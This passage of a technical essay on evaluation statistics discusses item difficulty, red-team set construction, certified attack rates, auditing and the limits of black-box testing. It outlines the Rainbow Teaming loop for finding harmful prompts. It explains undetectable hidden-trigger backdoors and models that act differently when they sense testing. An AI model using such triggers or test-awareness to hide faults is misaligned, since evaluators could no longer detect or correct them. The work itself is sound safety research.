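Discrimination seems to transfer less well than difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected items using parameters estimated in one language and tested how well they reproduced the results of held-out AI models in another. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation was 0.877 with the Rasch model, which uses only difficulty, 0.777 with the two-parameter model, which adds discrimination, and 0.729 with a third parameter for guessing. On translated school mathematics, all three had correlations of about 0.95 or higher. For a new panel, these results favour selecting items by difficulty alone unless there is good evidence that their discrimination is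 stable.

Builders also want to know an item's difficulty before running anything. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) predicts results for new questions and treats transfer to a different kind of task as the harder case. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) had ten language models rate the difficulty of questions from Brazil's national school exam. The resulting order was useful, but the difficulty estimates were systematically wrong. Such ratings could help a builder choose which candidates to test, but they can't establish a 30% pass rate.

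Even perfectly estimated parameters can mislead if a single number can't describe a system's ability. Two dose assistants may have the same overall ability, while one is weaker on questions about infants and the other on questions about impaired kidneys. The Rasch model predicts the same pass rate for both on any set of items, so it will be wrong about a set of mostly infant questions. Leaked answers cause a similar problem, because they make an item easier for every system trained on it without changing the system's general ability.

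### Generators with a known answer

Difficulty by construction starts from a family of problems whose size the builder can control. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with $n$ disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time, never places a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to move the whole stack to another peg. Before the largest disk can move, the other $n-1$ must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again to end up on top of it. The minimum number of moves therefore satisfies $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$, which gives

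$$M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves with 10 disks and 32,767 with 15. These minimums are proven, so they hold for any system that attempts the puzzle. But they bound only the length of the answer, not the difficulty of finding it, since a program of a few lines can print the moves for any number of disks.

Most problems don't have such a formula. The builder can instead plant a solution by choosing the answer first and building the problem around it. Suppose each of a patient's medicines must be taken in either the morning or the evening, and each rule forbids one combination of times for three medicines. The builder picks a schedule at random and adds only rules that it satisfies. The finished problem therefore has a solution, and a short program can check any schedule an assistant proposes.

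A planted solution can be much longer than necessary. In one of Dsouza and colleagues' tasks, a model has to find arithmetic operations that turn a given starting number into a given final number. Subtraction in this task takes a number from itself, so it always gives zero. If the generator plants ten operations and the last is a subtraction, the final number is zero, and a single subtraction is also a correct answer. Dsouza and colleagues report that this task has several such degenerate solutions and that BeTaL missed its target by the most at the hardest setting. The number of planted steps is a lower bound on the work only if the builder proves that no shorter solution exists.

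### Hard problems and hard instances

The scheduling problem is a form of SAT, so it is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some schedules. This is a worst-case statement, so a generator may never produce a hard one. Refuters find errors made by a given algorithm, but they don't show that a generator's typical output is hard.

The difficulty of a random instance depends strongly on the number of rules per medicine. With $n$ medicines and $m$ random rules, each of the $2^n$ schedules satisfies a given rule with probability 7/8, so the expected number of valid schedules is $2^n(7/8)^m$. As $n$ grows, this tends to zero if there are more than about 5.19 rules per medicine, which proves that almost all large instances above that ratio have no solution. In experiments, the change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable occurs at about 4.27. In 1992, Mitchell, Selman and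 Levesque found that a standard solver needed the most computation near this threshold. With few rules, almost any sensible search finds a schedule, and with very many, it soon reaches a contradiction. A builder who wants hard instances should therefore generate them near the threshold, but the evidence that they are hard comes from experiments with known solvers, so a better solver might still solve them quickly.

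Planting a solution can make an instance easier by leaving clues. A rule about three medicines forbids one of eight combinations of times, but never the planted one. For any given medicine, four of the seven remaining combinations contain the opposite of its planted time, and only three contain the planted time. An assistant can therefore count the rules against each time and choose the one that fewer rules forbid. If 300 rules mention a medicine, this gives the planted time with over 99% probability. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005) removed this clue in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* by also excluding rules that would be broken if every planted time were reversed. This balances the counts, although another method may still succeed.

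A problem can be easy even if many methods fail on it. Suppose each rule instead specifies whether an odd or even number of three particular medicines are taken in the morning. Counting reveals nothing about the schedule, and methods that improve a schedule one medicine at a time tend to get stuck. But these rules are linear equations in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds a schedule quickly.

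A builder needs average-case hardness, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on most of the instances the generator produces, or at least on a stated share of them. P ≠ NP isn't known to imply this for any problem in NP. For a few problems, however, researchers can prove that random instances are about as hard as the worst ones.

The discrete logarithm problem is an example. The builder fixes a prime $p$ and a number $g$ whose powers give every nonzero value modulo $p$, picks a random $x$, and publishes $h = g^x \bmod p$. The task is to find $x$. Suppose a system solves 1% of these random items. To solve a particular $h$, someone can pick a random $r$ and ask the system for the exponent of $h \cdot g^r$. This new item is uniformly random whatever $h$ is, so the system solves it with probability 1%. Subtracting $r$ from a correct answer gives the exponent of $h$, which is easy to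 check. Repeating this with a new $r$ each time solves the original item after about 100 attempts on average. So if an efficient system cannot solve some $h$ even with repeated attempts, it must fail on almost all random items for the same $p$ and $g$.

Nobody has proved that the worst case is hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it. Proving that even one generator with known answers is hard on average would also prove P ≠ NP, so every guarantee of this type currently rests on an assumption. Such a guarantee is also of limited use in an evaluation. For a large prime, every current system would score close to zero, so the scores wouldn't distinguish between systems and would show nothing about medicine doses. For a smaller prime, the theory doesn't give a pass rate, so the builder has to measure it.

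### The River Crossing puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to language models that reason at length before they answer. As the researchers increased the size of each puzzle, accuracy eventually fell to zero on all four. In the River Crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

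For larger groups, the boat held three people. With that boat, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more, as Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he credited jointly to the AI model Claude Opus. The study had counted failures on these unsolvable puzzles as evidence about the models' reasoning. A short program would have revealed this. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 8,192 positions, which a computer can search in well under a second.

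Lawsen also objected to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The models had to list every move but could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is fewer than two per move for 15 disks. He reported that models could instead write a program that prints the solution. These objections don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11.

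A builder can avoid both mistakes by admitting an item only after confirming that it has a solution and that a full answer fits within the output limit. Planting a solution guarantees the first condition. If the set deliberately includes impossible puzzles, the scoring rule has to accept "no solution" as the correct answer for them.

### How quickly difficulty expires

An evaluation set that is hard for current AI systems can stop being hard within months. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve, in March 2025, when the best AI systems scored below 10% on it. The foundation verified a score of 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

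Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because the leading models were answering over 90% of MMLU's questions correctly by January 2025, which left little room to tell them apart. The best score in their first results on the new set was 13.4%, but they expected it to become easier quickly too and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

A statement about difficulty for tested systems should name the systems, their settings and the date of the fresh runs. "Each of these ten assistants failed at least 30% of the set in October 2026" stays true after better assistants appear, whereas "this set is hard" may not. A builder with a calibrated bank of items can assemble a harder set for stronger systems as long as enough difficult items remain. A builder with a problem generator can make the problems larger and measure again, but a new method can make every size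 easy, as writing a program does for the Tower of Hanoi.

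## Building and stopping a red-team set

People and programs build a red-team set by searching for prompts that make a model fail, so the number of failures they find is not a failure rate. For the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, published in July 2026, participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make an AI model misbehave, of which 4,216 became validated tests, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. That is about 10%, but the figure depends on how skilled the participants were, how often they repeated each other and how strict the validators were. The organizers published no failure rates.

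Automated searches have the same limitation. *CART* (2026) describes a system that uses each result to choose the next test. On every model with a baseline, the system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, but according to the paper, its results don't estimate failure rates in deployment. A builder therefore needs another way to state what a red-team set covers and decide when to stop searching.

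### Quotas for a list of harms

The simplest provable property is a quota for each type of harm. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, uses 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and a confidential official set, each with 1,000 English prompts per category, or 24,000 prompts in total. The prompts imitate either a user who asks outright for something harmful or one who knows a little about AI safety and adds misleading context. None imitate an expert who adapts each attempt to the model's previous reply.

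In mid-2026, MLCommons listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with over 24,000 prompts per language, and a separate benchmark for deliberate attacks as a draft version 0.5. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 477 test images across the whole family. An older MLCommons page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, calls the safety benchmark version 1.1, so anyone quoting a grade should also give its date and language.

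Anyone with access to the official set can verify the quotas by counting. The quotas guarantee a minimum number of prompts in each category, which limits how much the average can mask a bad result in one category. If a system gives no violating response to 1,000 prompts drawn independently from the suppliers' pool, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate for that pool is 0.3%. The top grade allows violations in at most 0.1% of responses, or one response in a category of 1,000. A system with a true rate of 0.3% has a 20% chance of meeting that limit.

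A quota doesn't determine what counts as a failure. For medical advice, AILuminate's graders check whether a response contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. An assistant that recommends doses could therefore pass with ten times the right dose if it also suggested consulting a doctor.

MLCommons' draft *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* shows how much a result can depend on the kind of user the prompts imitate. It first measures a system's behaviour without an attack, using 1,200 public safety prompts, and then tests the system under attack. Of 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack, and six of those dropped two grades. MLCommons cautions that the automated evaluator's error rates are still too high for high-stakes decisions.

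### Searching for a prompt in every cell

Quotas for harms don't ensure that the prompts vary in style. A builder can instead draw up a grid with types of harm as rows and styles of request as columns, and search for an effective prompt in each cell. Quality-diversity search is a family of methods for this. Samvelyan and colleagues applied it to language models in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). In outline, it works as follows:

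1. Take a prompt that is already in the grid and choose a cell to aim for.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's harm and style.
3. Send the new prompt to the system under test.
4. Have a judge model compare the response with the one produced by the cell's current prompt, and keep whichever prompt did more harm.

Suppose the health service uses ten harms and ten styles, and the search fills 93 of the 100 cells with prompts that cause a failure. If those failures recur on fresh runs and a person confirms them, the service has proved that 93 combinations can defeat this assistant. The service still doesn't know whether the assistant resists the other seven, because the rewriting model may be bad at producing them.

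Even a full grid covers only the two factors that define it. A covering array also starts from a list of combinations, but it includes each one whether or not the system fails on it. The prompts from a quality-diversity search depend on the system the builder searched against. If a later assistant passes all 93 prompts, the developers have fixed those failures, or at least the responses to those particular prompts, but another search might fill the same cells again.

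*Rainbow Teaming* reported attack success rates above 90% for every model it tested. The rates cover prompts that the search kept because they worked, so they don't measure how often other attacks succeed. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts per cell, which makes the set more varied.

### Certifying a distribution of attacks

A failure rate for attacks requires a distribution of attacks. The builder writes a random procedure that produces attack prompts, draws prompts from it independently, and applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to the results. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al.) introduced LLMCert-B, a method that does this. It adds randomly generated prefixes to prompts that differ only in the group of people they mention, then bounds the probability that the model's responses are unbiased.

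Suppose 20 of 50 prompts from such a procedure make the dose assistant fail. The two-sided 95% interval for its failure rate is 26% to 55%. The lower end is useful to a red team because it shows that anyone who can run the same procedure will succeed at least a quarter of the time. If none of the 50 prompts works, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.8%. That bound applies only to this procedure, so a person who writes better prompts could still succeed every time.

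*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) extends this approach to conversations. It generates sequences of questions by moving at random from one question to a related one. For the worst model, it certifies that at least 70% of the conversations from one distribution built this way produce a catastrophic response. The distribution can include a rule for adapting to refusals, provided that the rule is fixed in advance and each conversation starts afresh. Each whole conversation then counts as one draw.

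### How likely is the next attempt to find something new?

When a search has produced many failures, the builder will want to know how many kinds remain undiscovered. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers a related question. If $f_1$ is the number of failure types seen exactly once in $n$ attempts, then

$$\Pr(\text{the next attempt reveals an unseen type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

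With 12 such types in 2,000 attempts, the estimate is 0.6%.

To see why types seen once matter, suppose each attempt triggers a given type with probability $p$. The chance that the type appears exactly once in $n$ attempts is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so the type adds $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the average value of $f_1/n$. This is also the chance that $n-1$ attempts miss the type and the next one triggers it. If each attempt triggers at most one type, summing over all types gives the formula. The builder doesn't need to know how many types there are or how common they are.

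If an estimate of 0.6% is right, another 1,000 attempts have a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one new type, so a low estimate is not necessarily a reason to stop. The estimate also depends on how narrowly the builder defines each type of failure. If every failing prompt counts as its own type, nearly all types will have appeared once, and the estimate will be close to the share of attempts that produce a failure. To get a bound instead of an estimate, the builder can freeze the list of types and make 500 fresh attempts by the same procedure. If none reveals a new type, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt will reveal one is also 0.6%.

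The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and come from a fixed distribution. A search that adapts to its results breaks this assumption. Suppose 500 varied attempts reveal ten failure types once each, so the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is 2%. The team then spends 1,500 attempts on variations of those failures, finding nothing new but seeing six of the ten types again. Only four types have now been seen exactly once, so the formula gives 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%, although another varied attempt is as likely as before to reveal a new type.

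Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In 2018, Böhme proposed treating fuzzing like a species survey, where each input is an observation and each program behaviour is a species. Many fuzzers, however, keep inputs that reach new code and generate further inputs from them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that, for such fuzzers, the usual estimators substantially understate the chance of a new discovery. A tester who relies on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level. The paper introduces estimators that address this bias for fuzzers. A human red team changes its approach less predictably, so it is safer to apply Good-Turing only to a separate batch of attempts from a fixed procedure.

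### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to show

A search for failures in a small test is weak evidence of what will happen across millions of conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts that come close to causing a failure. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may produce only refusals in a short test even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

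Small probabilities add up. If a million users each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, so Jones and colleagues forecast how effective the best prompt will be in a larger sample. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

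which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, then

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for large $\psi$, with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 halved the exponent. If this trend continues, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase. The best prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about $10^{-1.5}$, or 3%, and the best in 100,000 about 18%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably show no failures.

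To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against results from up to 90,000 other requests. In most tests, they measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

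The forecast for the most effective request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the curve-fitting method. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasting method correctly predicted three times in four whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time.

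These forecasts give no upper bound. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that a straight line fitted to only ten scores continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A builder can reasonably delay a release because of a bad forecast, but treating a good one as proof of safety would be much riskier, especially when the concern is a determined attacker.

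### Adaptive testing with a valid error rate

Red-teamers want to choose each test based on the previous one and stop when they have seen enough. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when they do this. A tester who checks the result after every item and continues until it looks significant will eventually fail even a good system. Anytime-valid methods control the error probability no matter when the tester stops.

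For a single prompt, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sequence of confidence intervals intended to hold at every sample size at once. The tester draws independent answers and stops when the interval lies entirely above or below the permitted failure rate. The method gives the tester freedom to choose when to stop, but doesn't extend that freedom to choosing what to test.

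*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) allows both. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of use, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a required level. The auditor bets against the claim that no such group exists, trying to disprove it.

Suppose the dose assistant must answer at least 90% of questions correctly in every group that makes up 5% or more of use. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each question, the auditor picks a group and bets that the assistant's accuracy there is only 70%. A program then draws a question from the group at random. A wrong answer multiplies the money by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and a correct one multiplies it by $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

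$$0.9 \times \frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 1,$$

and if the accuracy is higher, the average is below 1. So if the assistant meets the requirement, the auditor can't expect to gain, whichever groups they pick. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who stops when it does and reports a failure mode has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

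Three wrong answers in a row are enough to reach 20. If the accuracy in the chosen group is 70%, it takes about 20 questions. An auditor who needs time to find the right group can lose most of the stake on early guesses, so one version of the method divides it among possible starting times.

The auditor has to draw prompts at random from the group. Repeated failures on one clever prompt don't establish a failure mode, because that prompt may make up far less than 5% of use. The method is therefore better for finding weak areas of ordinary use than for finding rare attacks.

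Zhou and colleagues tried this approach on a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the required level was 83%. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories still learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the weak group from the start could establish the failure after 15 to 25 observations.

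An evaluator can stop early only to fail a system. To pass a system, the evaluator has to reject a different claim, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of $m$ observations. An auditor who has found nothing so far may still find a failure mode with the next choice, and Zhou and colleagues prove that before the $m$-th observation, no anytime-valid test can pass a good system more often than the test's permitted error rate.

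From the $m$-th observation on, the evaluator can place the opposite bet. If the bet is that accuracy is 98%, each correct answer multiplies the money by about 1.09, and 36 correct answers in a row bring it above 20, at which point the assistant has passed this audit. In the simulations, systems with a real failure mode often passed audits that used a fixed sampling plan, because the plan rarely drew many samples from the weak group.

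Zhou and colleagues prove that passing corresponds to having no failure modes only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy eventually finds a failure mode whenever one exists. They don't say how large a budget a particular system needs. The builder still needs evidence that the auditor is good at finding failures.

### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

The likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for clean benchmark results can also express that evidence, with the success rates of whole campaigns in place of harm rates. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

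$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by $0.1/0.9$, which divides them by nine. Kaur also expresses this as 3.17 bits, where one bit halves the odds. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, and five are weaker evidence than one in the first case.

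| Unsuccessful test | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Bits | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 9 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 | 7.6 |

An attack success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a red team. When a method that can break any system fails, the failure gives information only if the method fails more often against safe systems than against unsafe ones. A campaign that separates safe systems from unsafe ones well can replace many prompts. A fixed benchmark with the per-prompt rates in the first row would need about 4,400 prompts to match one campaign from the second row.

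This comparison is valid only if the campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, hasn't run 100 independent tests. If the expert starts from a bad idea, all 100 prompts may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires a new campaign with a different person or random seed and no access to the first campaign's results. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting prompts as trials.

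To estimate $q_1$, the team needs a positive control, a system known to have the problem the red-teamers are looking for. The health service could train a version of the dose assistant to give dangerous doses under certain conditions, and ask red-teamers who don't know the conditions to find them. If they fail, their failure to find the problem in the real assistant would be little evidence that it isn't there. The team also needs campaigns against acceptable systems to estimate $q_0$, but it is harder to be sure that a system is acceptable.

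A few controls give only rough estimates. Suppose a team runs ten campaigns against unsafe systems, of which nine succeed, and ten against acceptable systems, of which one succeeds. The observed rates are 90% and 10%, but the one-sided 95% bounds are a lower bound of 61% for $q_1$ and an upper bound of 39% for $q_0$. At those bounds, an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that a system is unsafe by only 1.5, rather than the 9 implied by the observed rates.

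The control's fault must also resemble the dangerous fault the team is looking for. If it is obvious, the team will find it easily, and $q_1$ will be too high for subtler faults. Kaur points out a similar problem with models that behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. A campaign may reliably expose the control and still miss the same fault in the real system. Every campaign could miss a fault that appears only after a hidden trigger.

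## Recognising a specification that no black-box test can meet

For some specifications, one can prove in advance that even the best tester would need more answers from the system than anyone can collect. A red team that misses a hidden trigger may have been unlucky or unskilled, but under such a specification more skill would not have helped. A builder who recognises this early can change the specification before spending the budget.

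It helps to check which test results could prove or refute the requirement. One wrong dose refutes "The assistant never gives a wrong dose", but a clean result proves it only if the items include every possible question. "The assistant eventually answers every question" can't be refuted, because an assistant that has been silent for an hour might still reply. Changing "eventually" to "within a minute" makes it refutable. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) works out which requirements tests can refute and which they can verify, when testing has to end and a computer must be able to judge the result.

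### A fault hidden among a trillion questions

Suppose the patient's weight and height can each take 1,024 values. Together with the ten factors, they give $2^{40}$ dose questions, or about 1.1 trillion, which can be numbered with 40 bits. The health service wants to know, to within 500, how many of these questions the assistant gets wrong. A theorem by Wu and colleagues implies that about 275 million queries are not enough.

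The proof uses two kinds of system, and a coin toss decides which kind the tester faces. One kind never fails, while the other fails only on 1,001 consecutive question numbers, starting at a random place. (Such a run could consist of questions that share one combination of the ten factors and one weight, and cover nearly every height.)

1. Any one question falls in the run with a probability of about 1,001 in 1.1 trillion. With 275 million questions, the chance that at least one falls in it is no more than about 1/4.
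2. Choosing questions adaptively doesn't help. Until the first failure, every answer is correct, so the tester asks exactly what they would have asked a perfect system.
3. A faulty system therefore produces a clean result at least 3/4 of the time, and the tester has to give the same estimate as for a perfect one. If that estimate is 500 or less, it is wrong for the faulty system, and these cases make up at least $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$ of the total. If it is above 500, it is wrong for the perfect system, which is half of the total.

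Either way, the tester is wrong at least 3/8 of the time. A tester who picks questions at random is a mixture of testers who don't, so the same limit applies on average, and at least one system must defeat that tester at least as often. In general, with $b$ binary digits, no tester can count the failures of every system to within $M$ with probability 2/3 using $T$ queries if

$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{b-2}.$$

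For 40 digits and a margin of 500, this gives $2^{38}/1{,}001$, or about 274.6 million. At one cent per answer, the health service could spend $2.7 million and still not know. Asking every 1,001st question would catch every run of this length, but it would take about 1.1 billion items.

Even a simple system can hide the fault. It only has to compare the question's number with two stored numbers, the start and the end of the run, which takes fewer than 150 logic gates for 40 digits. A few thousand bits are enough to describe such a circuit, so the tester can ask far more questions than the description has bits and still miss the fault. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, but they prove the theorem only for circuits.

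### Faults that are rare in testing and common in use

A fault that affects one test question in a billion could still matter, because such questions may be much more common in use than in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint from February, studies systems that misbehave only on certain trigger inputs. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

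Let $t$ be the share of trigger inputs in testing and $u$ the share in use. (Srivastava calls them ε and δ, which have other meanings here.) Let $L$ be the difference between the system's failure rates on trigger inputs and on other inputs. A tester draws $m$ random items from the test distribution, has no data from actual use, and estimates the failure rate in use. Srivastava compares a safe system with one that has the trigger and proves that for at least one of them, the estimate's average error is at least

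$$\frac{uL}{4}(1-t)^m.$$

Suppose the dose assistant is always wrong when a question arrives in the format of one hospital's record system, and otherwise always right. If this format appears in one test item in 10,000 but in 10% of questions in use, a test of 1,000 items has a 90% chance of missing it. The formula then gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points. This figure is conservative, because a tester who has seen no failures can do no better than guess 5%, halfway between the possible failure rates of 0% and 10%, and be off by five points.

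With about 30,000 items, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, which would show that the fault exists but not that it will affect 10% of questions in use. Limiting how much more common a question can be in use than in the test doesn't help either, because the limit would have to be a factor of at least 1,000. Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate from a clean test of 1,000 items by that factor gives about 300%.

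For an adaptive tester, who may choose any input, Srivastava spreads the triggers at random so that every input has the same chance $t$ of being one. The results on earlier inputs give no hint about the next, so $m$ queries find a trigger with probability at most $mt$. The error is then at least

$$\frac{tL}{4}(1-mt).$$

In the example this is about 0.002 percentage points, a thousand times smaller than the bound for random testing. It is so small because triggers spread at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava points this out and concludes that a large gap between testing and use requires a cryptographic assumption. In his construction, whoever controls deployment has a secret that makes every input a trigger, while an efficient tester without the secret can hardly ever find one. The construction fails if the tester can compute the function that the system uses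 to recognise triggers.

His conclusion is too narrow, because an ordinary password produces the same gap without cryptography. Suppose the assistant misbehaves only when a question contains a particular random string of 40 characters, and software in one hospital adds this string to every question asked there. The assistant then misbehaves on all of the hospital's questions, but a tester who has never seen the string has to guess it. Anyone who sees one triggered question can copy the password, a weakness that cryptography can remove.

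### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a system for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few details. The bank wants to test for this before accepting the system.

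If the bank sees only outputs, the company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier. The construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone trigger the backdoor on a new input.

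For two specific methods of training simple networks, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the bank can read every weight and all the training data. The company follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank then can't meet a specification that requires it to show that no small change to an application can flip the decision, because no efficient test can distinguish a classifier with this property from one in which every application has a small change that flips the decision.

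*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to networks with many layers. The honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling which training procedure produced a given network. The backdoor lets its owner alter any input substantially while leaving the output unusually close to the original. The theorem requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Language models don't normally have such a first layer.

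The 2022 paper also discusses three defences. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the training correctly with random numbers it couldn't choose. This works if the company supplies only computing power, but it is much harder if it also supplies the expertise. The bank could instead train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors can survive that. Finally, the bank could add random noise to every input. This works only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes can be, because an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare larger changes.

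### Accepting a small failure rate

The simplest way to make an impossible specification achievable is to tolerate some failures. The table below uses the 1.1 trillion dose questions again. The third column shows the result of applying the theorem with a margin just under half the number of failures in the first column. The last column shows how many random items are needed for a 95% chance of detecting a system with the number of failures in the first column.

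| Failing questions | Failure rate | Queries that are not enough to count failures | Random items that detect the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 275 billion | More than the whole family |
| 1,001 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 275 million | 3.3 billion |
| 1,000,001 | 1 in 1.1 million | 275,000 | 3.3 million |
| 11 billion | 1% | 25 | 299 |

With a limit of 1%, the theorem no longer rules out anything a builder would want to do, and the usual guarantee from random sampling applies. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how people use the system. If every possible question is equally likely and a service answers ten million a year, a run of 1,001 bad questions will cause about one error every 110 years. This calculation doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because someone who knows where the run is can cause an error every time.

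### Restricting the class of systems

The builder can also keep a strict requirement and assume more about the system. Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example. Suppose a task has 40 on/off inputs, and the right answer is whether an odd number of the inputs in some fixed group are on. If the builder assumes the system computes a parity function, the system's only possible mistake is to use the wrong group.

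A wrong parity function disagrees with the correct one on exactly half of all cases. The two functions use different groups of on/off inputs, so at least one input affects only one of them. If we pair the cases that differ only in that input, switching it changes one function's answer and not the other's, so the functions agree on one case in each pair and disagree on the other. A system with a wrong parity function therefore passes 20 random items with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

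There are about 1.1 trillion possible parity functions here, but one fixed set of 40 items distinguishes them all. Each item turns on a single input, and the answer shows whether that input is in the system's group. The task has as many possible inputs as the dose example, so the assumption reduces the work from hundreds of millions of queries to 40.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the system belongs to the class. A system that computes the right parity function except on a hidden run of 1,001 cases would almost certainly pass all 40 items. The builder therefore needs evidence from outside the test, such as the program's source code, that the assumption is true.

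### Checking answers against each other

For some tasks, the tester can check whether a system is at least close to such a class. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed a method that uses relations between correct answers. A function $f$ is linear in their sense if

$$f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$$

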